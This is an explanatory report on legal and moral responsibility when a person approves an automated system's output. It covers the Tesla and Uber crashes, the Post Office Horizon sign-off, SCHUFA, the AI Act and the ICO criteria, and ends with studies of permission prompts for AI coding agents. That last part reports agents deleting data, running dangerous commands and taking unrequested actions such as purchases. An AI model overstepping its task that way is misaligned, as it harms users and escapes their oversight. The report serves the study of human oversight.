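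Tesla (2025) later set out the argument in full in a motion to the trial court. McGee had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. In the last 75 seconds the car gave him one audible alert and four visual warnings, including one that the car would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. He admitted that he was responsible for controlling the car. Tesla argued that a maker is not liable just because its product gave somebody the opportunity to be careless.

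Judge Beth Bloom had already rejected this argument before the trial. Her order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) held that McGee's admission did not make him the only proximate cause. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for obstacles. The plaintiffs also had evidence that Tesla's design had made drivers, including McGee, complacent, and that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads where it knew the system was unlikely to work well. A jury could therefore find that Tesla had contributed to McGee's negligence. Bloom conceded that no design change could guarantee that McGee would have left his phone alone, but the plaintiffs did not need that guarantee to get to trial.

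In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Compensation for both victims totaled $129 million before it was divided, according to Hoodline (2026). *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the CarComplaints website, gives the amounts Tesla has to pay. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| Claim | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
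| Estate of Naibel Benavides Leon | $59.00 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.00 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Both | $129.00 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of $242.57 million against Tesla.

So far, a supervisor's negligence has not relieved the maker of liability, though it did reduce the compensation the maker owed by two thirds. The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled with him, but few drivers could pay anything close to $86 million.

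It probably mattered that the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had supervised nothing and accepted no terms. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the person suing was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla blameless, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. After the Benavides verdict, Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggested that blaming the driver might no longer work with juries. One verdict is weak evidence for this, and these jurors still put most of the blame on the driver.

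Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, arguing that McGee's share should have been "much closer to 100% than 67%". She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that the ruling would make manufacturers insure against their most reckless customers and discourage them from adding safety features. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that also supports Tesla, argues that punitive damages are unavailable, partly because the driver bore most of the fault. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit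 punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cap would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and news outlets do not appear to have reported a decision by early December. If the appeals court holds that McGee was the sole cause, developers of AI agents will have a strong precedent to cite. A ruling that the car was not defective, or that the punitive damages were too high, would help them much less because it would not depend on what the supervisor did.

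### When the operator really was careless

The cases of Vasquez and McGee are hard to use in defense of operators. Each was supposed to watch the road, had a working brake pedal, and was looking elsewhere. McGee was also speeding up. It isn't obvious that either was a moral crumple zone, meaning someone who takes more blame than their control justifies. A reader of Elish could easily conclude that an operator who shares the fault with others has none, and Herzberg's family would have reason to object.

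Elish says plainly that the operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident and made it worse, and objects only to accounts that stop there. On this reading, the idea of a moral crumple zone is mainly useful as a reminder to look for people the account leaves out. In Tempe, these were the Uber managers who removed the second person from the car and did not watch the camera footage. They were missing from the criminal case no matter how careless Vasquez, the test driver, was.

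Another objection is that people may pay more attention when they know they will have to answer for a mistake, which is one reason for having a pilot in command at all. A 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick provides some support for this. Students performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors from relying on the aid. If courts and employers always excused approvers, some approvers would probably read even less than they do now.

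But accountability can only improve attention that a person is able to give. The students could check the aid against other instruments, but the operators at Three Mile Island had nothing reliable to check, and threatening to punish them would not have helped them find out the water level. Long periods of monitoring also reduce attention. Elish cites research that found that pilots' awareness generally decreased as automation increased, and that their skills decayed when they stopped using them. McGee knew he was responsible for the car and bent down for his phone anyway. One driver proves little, since nobody writes about the drivers whom responsibility kept alert, but his case does show that telling people they are responsible is an unreliable safety measure.

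Blame can also make companies more careful. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, which probably did more to keep operators attentive than Vasquez's conviction could. To make both approvers and developers careful, the law has to hold each liable for their own carelessness, which comparative fault can do.

Elish's concept gives no rule for dividing blame, an objection she does not really answer. It implies that responsibility should roughly follow control, but there is no unit for measuring control. McGee controlled the accelerator and Tesla controlled where Autopilot would work, and nothing in the concept shows whether Tesla's share should have been 10%, 33% or 60%. Asking who could have prevented the accident doesn't help much, because both could have. Comparative fault has no formula either, but it does at least require a jury to hear both sides and settle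 on a number.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think Elish's concept is also incomplete because it describes only the blame that operators absorb after a failure. Operators quietly do much of the corrective work that prevents failures, and the technology gets the credit. For example, an employee who reviews an agent's payments might catch nineteen wrong ones in a year, and the developer would report a year of almost perfect payments. If the employee then missed the twentieth, the record would show one wrong payment and the name of the person who approved it. A court would need to know about the other nineteen to judge the employee fairly, but many systems probably don't record them in a way that makes them easy to count.

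### What the human is there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that lawmakers often require a human in an automated decision without saying what that person is supposed to do. It also warns that a badly designed combination of human and machine can have the weaknesses of both rather than the strengths.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine roles for a person in an automated system. The person may correct the system's errors, provide resilience by stopping it in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, or protect the dignity of someone who should not have to deal with a machine. The person may also be there to bear liability, to show that somebody considered the matter, to slow the process down, to keep a job in human hands, or to help people use the system. They want lawmakers to choose the roles openly and then regulate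 the whole arrangement so that the person can perform them.

These roles have different requirements. A programmer who is supposed to correct an agent's commands needs to see what each command will affect and have the time and skill to evaluate it. A programmer who is only there to slow the agent down needs little more than a prompt that interrupts it. A programmer who is only there to bear liability just has to be named as the approver. A company treats its approvers unfairly if it equips them only to bear liability and then complains that they failed to correct errors. It might also mislead its customers, who hear that a person reviews every action and assume that the review can catch mistakes.

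This approach gives a court better questions than "who had control?", though it does not produce percentages either. In Tempe, Vasquez's role was to correct the car's errors and to stop it in an emergency. She had the means to do this and did not use them, which supports holding her responsible for something. Uber had her do this alone at night, although the task was known to dull attention, and hardly checked whether she was doing it. That supports holding Uber responsible too, even if Vasquez was also at fault.

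Ben Green is more sceptical that better-designed roles can solve the problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from various governments. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that they shared two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, because they struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and to correct it when it is wrong. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for the harm to the officials who use them.

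Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show, with evidence, that the people overseeing it can do what the agency says they will do. The public could then review and reject the plan. Applied to an agent's approval steps, this would require a developer to show from tests that users notice a harmful command when they see one, not just that a prompt exists. Even without a statute, a court could use such tests as evidence of whether the prompt was a reasonable safeguard.

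This standard may be too strict for some products. A small developer might be unable to afford such tests, and an agent with imperfect human review could still cause less harm than the unaided person it replaces. Green was writing about governments, which can deny someone bail or benefits, and a homeowner's insurance agent has no such power. It would be reasonable to ask for more evidence when an approved action could do serious or irreversible harm than when the user can undo the action.

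Recent work on oversight largely supports Green's worry. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they can recognise when something is wrong and have the power to act on it. They also treat oversight as a job that an organisation has to assign, train people for and give them time to do, so a developer or employer that adds an approval button has done only a small part of the work.

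Medsker and Virmani make similar demands of AI agents. The approver should see why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether the action is reversible, and should have time to consider this before the agent proceeds. A refusal should stop the agent from acting. They think that most current approval steps offer none of this and serve mainly as shields against liability. The article does not survey products, so "most" is best taken as an informed impression.

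### When an overseer has to answer

All these replies assume that overseers are responsible only for what they could have noticed and stopped, which leaves little responsibility for anyone when an agent takes hundreds of small steps an hour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-group leader whose agent handles her professional correspondence. She would gain nothing from the agent if she approved every message, but if she looked only at monthly patterns, she would find out about a leaked manuscript long after the leak.

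They argue that she should do much of her overseeing before the agent starts, by writing down rules, values and limits, including when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards she would inspect the logs and revise the rules. She would still get approval prompts, but only in the situations she had chosen in advance, so she would have fewer of them and more reason to read each one.

They hold that someone in this position is morally answerable for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability". Being answerable means owing the people affected an explanation that gives reasons. This is different from deserving punishment, and it does not by itself settle who should pay damages. If the agent sends a colleague's unpublished results to a journalist, the group leader should explain to the colleague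 what instructions she gave and why, rather than just reply that the software did it.

The paper also sorts failures into those of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which suggests a different place to look for responsibility. In the correspondence example, the group leader might have forgotten to tell the agent that unpublished work is confidential. If she did tell it, the software might have turned her instruction into a rule that covered only attachments. The agent might have had the correct rule and broken it. Or she might not have read logs that recorded earlier leaks. Her own conduct is the problem if she forgot the instruction or didn't read the logs. If the software distorted her rule or the agent broke it, the developer has more to explain, though she still owes the colleague an answer.

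This comes closer than Elish's concept to a method for dividing responsibility, although it still assigns no shares. It also carries a risk that Elish would recognise, because a user who only accepted the default settings might be told that they "set the agenda" and be held answerable for everything that followed. The paper discusses the danger of an illusion of control. Its argument is most convincing where the person could have set different limits and understood what those limits would do.

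That condition distinguishes between people who look the same in an approval log. The group leader chose her agent and wrote its rules. An employee who presses "approve" in a system their employer bought and configured may have had no say in what the agent could do, when it would ask, or how many requests would arrive in an hour. If answerability rests on an earlier chance to take precautions, the employer owes most of the explanation for those choices. The employee has to answer for how they used any chance they had to refuse.

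## Post Office accounts and SCHUFA credit scores: courts that looked behind a signature

The British Post Office required the thousands of people who ran its branches to sign off accounts produced by its faulty Horizon software, and treated any shortfall as a debt. Their position was much like that of an employee who has to press "approve" in a system that somebody else configured. In 2019 the High Court in London decided how much such a sign-off proved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored people automatically but left the formal decision about a loan to the bank. Neither case was about who caused an injury, so neither court decided whether an approval can be a superseding cause, but both had to work out what a person's approval amounted to in practice.

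### How a branch closed its books

Subpostmasters run post offices under contract, often in their own shops. Around 2000, the state-owned Post Office replaced their paper accounts with Horizon, a system that Fujitsu later took over. Many subpostmasters began seeing shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted some of them, and some went to prison. About 550 people, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"*, had to establish what Horizon's menus did, because the two sides disagreed until after the trial.

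Every four or five weeks, subpostmasters compared the cash and stock in the branch with Horizon's figures. If Horizon's total was higher, the branch had a shortfall. The Post Office also sent "transaction corrections", which changed a branch's accounts when they did not match other records, such as those of the lottery company. To start the next trading period, the subpostmaster had to complete a Branch Trading Statement, which meant dealing with every shortfall and correction.

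The subpostmaster could pay a shortfall at once or choose to "settle centrally". Fraser found that this meant accepting the debt and paying later, although it sounds as if head office would look into the matter. The Post Office had argued at trial that choosing this option put the amount in dispute. To reach that option, the subpostmaster had to press "accept now". The software did not record disagreement, so a statement with £3,000 of disputed items looked the same as one that the subpostmaster fully accepted.

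The only way to dispute a figure was to phone a helpline. It was hard to get through, and Fraser saw no sign that a call had led to an investigation for any of the six claimants whose cases he examined. Some operators suggested workarounds that let the branch move on to the next period but left the disputed amount in place, and a few weeks later the Post Office would pursue it as a debt. One claimant, Mrs Stockdale, received a demand and wrongly assumed that somebody had investigated and ruled against her.

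A subpostmaster who persisted could usually get, at best, time to pay, typically through a year of deductions from future earnings. If Horizon then showed another shortfall, the debt grew until the Post Office suspended the subpostmaster. The claimants' barrister called this a "debt trap".

Subpostmasters also had little chance of finding the error themselves. Fujitsu could retrieve detailed records, but a Post Office employee wrote in 2010 that "we don't hand over Horizon logs" to subpostmasters. Under a company flow chart from about 2012, staff were not to take a complaint further unless the subpostmaster could give the day and time of the fault. Subpostmasters discovered most shortfalls only at the end of a trading period, and Horizon did not show them enough information to trace the shortfalls to their source.

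Some faults were invisible at the branch. Notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff describe one that affected about 40 branches. A discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the central accounts, so the subpostmaster signed off believing that everything balanced.

The Post Office knew the sign-off was a problem. An internal review in 2008 recorded a complaint that subpostmasters "are forced to accept debts they do not agree with". A legal comment in the same review warned that a court would probably think it unreasonable to make them accept a correction on the day it arrived. The review still rejected a proposal for a "dispute" button, reasoning that it would only cause delay and make staff send the evidence again.

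### A settled account

The Post Office based its argument on the law of agency. An agent, in this sense, is a person who acts for someone else, such as a subpostmaster who handles the Post Office's cash. Agents who hand over an account are usually bound by it unless they can prove that it contains a mistake, and courts are even more reluctant to reopen an account that both sides have agreed. The Post Office wanted to apply these rules to Branch Trading Statements, so that a subpostmaster who had signed one would have to prove that Horizon was wrong.

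Under the older of the two standard contracts, subpostmasters were liable only for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. If the signed statement had established the debt, the Post Office could have recovered the money without showing what the subpostmaster had done wrong. Fraser noted that the Post Office already ignored the requirement of fault in its demand letters.

Fraser rejected the argument for two main reasons. First, the subpostmasters' duty to keep accounts came from their contracts, which required them to use whatever form the Post Office prescribed. General rules about accounts that agents freely agree could not override those terms. Second, the Post Office could not treat subpostmasters' acceptance of figures as agreement when its own form made them include figures they disputed. A subpostmaster who signed such a statement was also not "deliberately" giving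 a false account, because the contract required the statement.

The Post Office replied that a disputed amount did not count as part of the account. Fraser found that in practice the amount stayed in the account and the Post Office collected it. He added that making subpostmasters prove the mistake would require them "to perform the impossible". Even if the statements had been settled accounts, he would have reopened them, because holding subpostmasters to them would have been unconscionable.

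An earlier judge had reached a very different result in *Post Office Ltd v Castleton* (2007). Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who defended himself without a lawyer, had signed off his accounts and accepted that his entries and the arithmetic were correct. The judge concluded that Horizon must have been working properly and that a shortfall of £22,963.34 was real. Fraser declined to follow that decision, partly because nobody had explained to the earlier judge that Horizon gave subpostmasters no way to mark an item as disputed. An AI developer's log of approvals could mislead a court in the same way if nobody shows the court what the approver saw and could do.

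Fraser's ruling covers only trading periods in which the subpostmaster had contacted the helpline about a shortfall or a disputed correction. The caller did not have to use any special words, which mattered because an operator had asked one claimant, Mrs Stubbs, whether she wanted to report "a dispute" after she had already called many times. Fraser's reasoning about forced acceptance also seems to apply to subpostmasters who never called, because they had no more choice about pressing "accept now". But he did not decide that, and the Post Office could have argued that their silence meant consent.

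Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to prepare payments, and an assistant has to click "accept all" before the month's accounts can be closed. The agent pays a supplier twice, and the employer tries to deduct the loss from the assistant's wages. The click should not count as an admission, by analogy with *Bates*, especially if the assistant had reported a problem. The ruling is much less useful to a supplier or customer suing the agent's developer, because Fraser made no findings about breach, causation or loss.

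He also left the reliability of Horizon to a second trial, which the Post Office lost in December 2019. In the first volume of its report, the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that both the original Horizon and its 2010 replacement sometimes showed gains and losses that were "illusory". Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this about the replacement. Subpostmasters using the replacement therefore had to sign off figures that some people at the Post Office knew might be false.

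That volume deals mainly with the human cost and compensation, and Williams left the evidence about who knew what for a later volume. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry plans to publish the remaining volumes together. In June 2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reported that they were very unlikely to appear before September. Until then, Fraser's judgment is the best guide to the sign-off procedure.

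### A refused loan in Germany

The Post Office designed the approval step and then used it against the approvers. SCHUFA, a German credit agency with no approval step of its own, calculated a score that predicted how likely a person was to repay a loan. It sold the score to banks, which decided whether to lend.

According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer whose loan application had failed because of such a score asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind it and to erase data. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and treated the details as a trade secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, and the consumer took the case to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation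 (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. It must also provide safeguards, which normally include the chance to contest the decision and have a human review it. A related article entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

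SCHUFA argued that it had not made a decision. In the National Law Review's summary, any harm to the consumer came from the independent decisions of the companies that used the score. An AI developer makes a similar argument when it says that its software only proposes actions and a person decides.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU saw that treating the calculation of the score as only preparation would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to meet the conditions in Article 22 or explain its logic. Any duty to give an explanation to a person refused a loan would fall on the bank, which generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The bank might also say that its own decision was not "solely" automated, because an employee had approved it.

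The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The lender's formal power to decide otherwise does not change this.

The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders used the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and did not study how bank employees worked. According to that description, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* infers that the involvement of people at the banks made no difference, because they followed the score nearly every time.

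The court did not say how strong the influence has to be. If a bank's staff refuse 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score clearly matters a great deal, but the staff may still have thought about each application, because careful employees would often agree with an accurate score. Cases where the file contradicted the score would be more revealing, for example because the agency had confused the applicant with someone else who had not paid a bill. If employees refused those applicants too, their approval of the score was probably nominal.

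### What a supplier can take from SCHUFA

A supplier cannot avoid Article 22 just by writing in its contract that the customer makes the final decision, because whether the article applies depends on how the customer uses the output. In the Alabama ruling on HeartWise's heart-test program, by contrast, a licence agreement that left final decisions to physicians defeated a negligence claim. A supplier in SCHUFA's position has good reason to find out how often its customers depart from its scores and why, since its own legal duties depend on the answer.

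The ruling's reach over software companies is limited, because SCHUFA held the data and calculated the scores for its own business. The GDPR places the duties in Article 22 on a "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A developer that licenses a scoring program to a bank, which runs it on its own data, will often not be a controller. The bank would then have to comply, and could not do so by having an employee merely pass on the program's answer. Article 22 also covers only decisions about a person that affect them significantly, so it would not normally apply to an agent that deletes a bakery's order records.

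SCHUFA did not necessarily break the law, either. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden, which, as Michalsons explains, had to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

Above all, *SCHUFA* is a ruling on data protection, not on causation of injury. It decides who has to justify and explain an automated decision, but not who must pay if the decision causes a loss. To get compensation for a breach of the GDPR, people have to prove that the breach caused their damage. A court deciding an ordinary negligence claim could still find that the bank employee's approval was a superseding cause, or divide the loss between the bank and the supplier. At most, an injured person could borrow from *SCHUFA* the argument that a formal power to refuse means little if nobody uses it.

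### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight earlier, when a developer designs the system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively in use. As far as is appropriate, these overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

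A system designed like Horizon's sign-off would fall far short of these requirements, because the person approving the figures could neither see what was wrong with them nor override them. Horizon itself was ordinary accounting software, so the Act would not cover it. The Act is more relevant to SCHUFA's scores. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that AI systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

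*SCHUFA* helps to expose a weakness in Article 14. The article requires the developer to make oversight possible, but for most systems it does not require anyone to check each output. The main exception is identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank could therefore have a well-designed override button that its employees almost never press. Article 14 also does not itself require developers to prove through tests that overseers catch errors, a requirement Ben Green proposed for government algorithms.

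These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that the rules on prohibited practices and AI literacy had already begun to apply.

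The Act relies mainly on regulators and fines for enforcement, not on lawsuits by injured people. But it could affect those lawsuits, because the EU's new product liability directive requires courts to presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. Article 14 will not govern the permission prompts of most coding and shopping agents, because they are not high-risk systems.

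### Britain's five criteria

The most specific official test of human involvement comes from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Under a 2025 statute, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement." The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published in draft on March 31, sets out five criteria for meaningful involvement. The table applies them to a subpostmaster signing a disputed statement and to a bank employee who follows a credit score. The comparison is only illustrative, because the guidance covers significant decisions about people and has no bearing on the two judgments.

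| The person should | Subpostmaster | Bank employee |
|---|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Could count the cash, but the count did not remove the shortfall | Could review the application before refusing it |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Could influence little except when to pay | Could, if the bank allowed exceptions |
| Have discretion and authority to change the decision | No | Possibly, depending on the bank's rules |
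| Have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Bates asked for more training and the Post Office refused | Unlikely, because SCHUFA kept the details secret |
| Take account of the relevant data and factors | Could not get the detailed records | Had the application, but rarely departed from the score |

The subpostmaster had almost no power to refuse, so blaming them for signing would be unfair. The bank employee may have had that power and not used it. An employee who could have spotted an obvious error bears some responsibility for missing it, and so does a bank that discouraged exceptions. Dr. Booth, who signed thirty hospital orders at once, was in a similar position to the employee because she had the authority to change any order on the list. A failure by either approver would not show that the supplier designed a good system.

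The ICO expects a person to apply the criteria to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The review also has to happen before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

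This affects standing permissions, because designing a system in advance does not count as human involvement in its later decisions. But the ICO accepts that a system may just apply a rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop takes. A landlord who tells an agent to reject anyone who wants to move in before June has made the decision. An instruction to reject "unreliable" tenants leaves the agent to evaluate each person, so it does not make the landlord meaningfully involved. Baum and Kiener's proposal that people do much of their overseeing in advance would therefore not satisfy the ICO on its own for decisions that need this kind of evaluation.

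Failing the test does not usually make a decision unlawful in Britain. Inside Privacy, a law blog, quotes the ICO's view that the 2025 changes replaced a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter limits apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account, but it does not bind them because the CJEU decided it after Brexit.

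Some evidence suggests that organisations overestimate how involved their staff are. In a report on recruitment, the ICO distinguished between people who can really influence a decision and those who act as a "rubber stamp". Inside Privacy reports that employers described hiring tools as "decision-support" although there was often no meaningful human involvement. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently. The ICO published the guidance for consultation, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI.

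The ICO also tells organisations to record how a person was involved in a decision. For an AI agent, a list of approval clicks would not be enough. Horizon recorded what subpostmasters accepted, but their objections were in the helpline's call logs, if anyone had written them down. A fair record would include both acceptances and objections, along with what the approver could see, whether they asked a question or refused, and what happened when they did.

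## Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands: the Claude Code study

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, much like the agent that deleted the bakery's order records. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that only about one in seven people refused a plainly dangerous command when a prompt asked them to approve it. The company then began replacing most prompts with an automated check. A court could use this evidence to decide whether a developer should have expected users to approve commands carelessly, and whether the developer had a better safeguard available.

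### What the programmer sees

A coding agent works in a loop in which the language model proposes an action and the program around it carries out the action, refuses it or asks the user. In Claude Code's manual mode, commands that only read files generally run without a prompt. For a typical command that needs approval, Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?"

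The prompt in that example offers three ways to approve the command and one way to refuse it. The user can allow the command once, allow it and stop further prompts for similar commands, or allow it and switch to the automated check. Unlike the subpostmasters who used Horizon, a programmer can refuse, and can usually type a reason for the agent to consider. But clicking "don't ask again" once can also allow similar commands in later sessions, because Claude Code saves a rule for that code repository. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

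*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial agents show the approver a raw command on a single line. That is enough information to approve a routine test, but the bakery's programmer also needed to know which directory the command would delete and what was in it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment for which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text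 had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the check disagreed, so the rest of this table can be worked out.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

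Using both safeguards together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a loss of attention known as approval fatigue. The check performed equally well throughout.

Outside the study, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively, but the percentage alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. It is more revealing that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They are clearly willing to refuse when they have an opinion about what they are reading, although many of these rejections are probably about how to do the work and not about danger.

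Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allowed nearly as much. About 62% had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

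The experiment has serious limits. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if the command had run, so a programmer whose own server was at stake would probably look harder. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Nor did it report how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous one, so some of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between testers who saw few prompts and those who saw many.

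Still, the gap is so large that it would probably remain even after a large correction. If real programmers were four times as likely to refuse as the testers, they would still approve nearly half of the dangerous commands. In a blog post with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not keep them safe. He also pointed out that the check had missed 11% of the commands.

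Anthropic also re-examined Claude Code sessions from real work in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval on may have been doing riskier work.

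### Attention, habit and the wording of the prompt

Independent researchers have also found a lot of inattention, though their participants caught more than Anthropic's testers did. The largest dataset comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 of their decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The average player missed a third of the threats, but players missed obviously destructive commands only 11.7% of the time.

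The players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, far more than in ordinary work. So the game can't show how often programmers normally miss a dangerous command. But it suggests that people can recognise one when they expect it, and that Anthropic's testers mostly lacked attention rather than skill. The players' vigilance also led them to block a harmless command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time.

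Programmers vary in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a share the researchers think is probably an underestimate. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

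Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

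In a second group, an automated check let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant for approval. The check flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them. A third group set standing rules before the day began and blocked fewer still. Most of their rules were "ask me", and they usually said yes when prompted. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

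The second group's result matters for the design of automated checks because a check can detect a problem and still fail to prevent it if it only asks the user. Claude Code's check normally blocks the action first. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to ordinary prompts.

A more informative prompt also seems to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers a series of requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a prompt that repeated the user's original restriction and explained what the action would do in light of earlier steps, they approved 24.2%. The median decision took longer with the more informative prompt, 33.2 seconds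 instead of 16.3, and people approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and it is uncertain how much its arrangement contributed.

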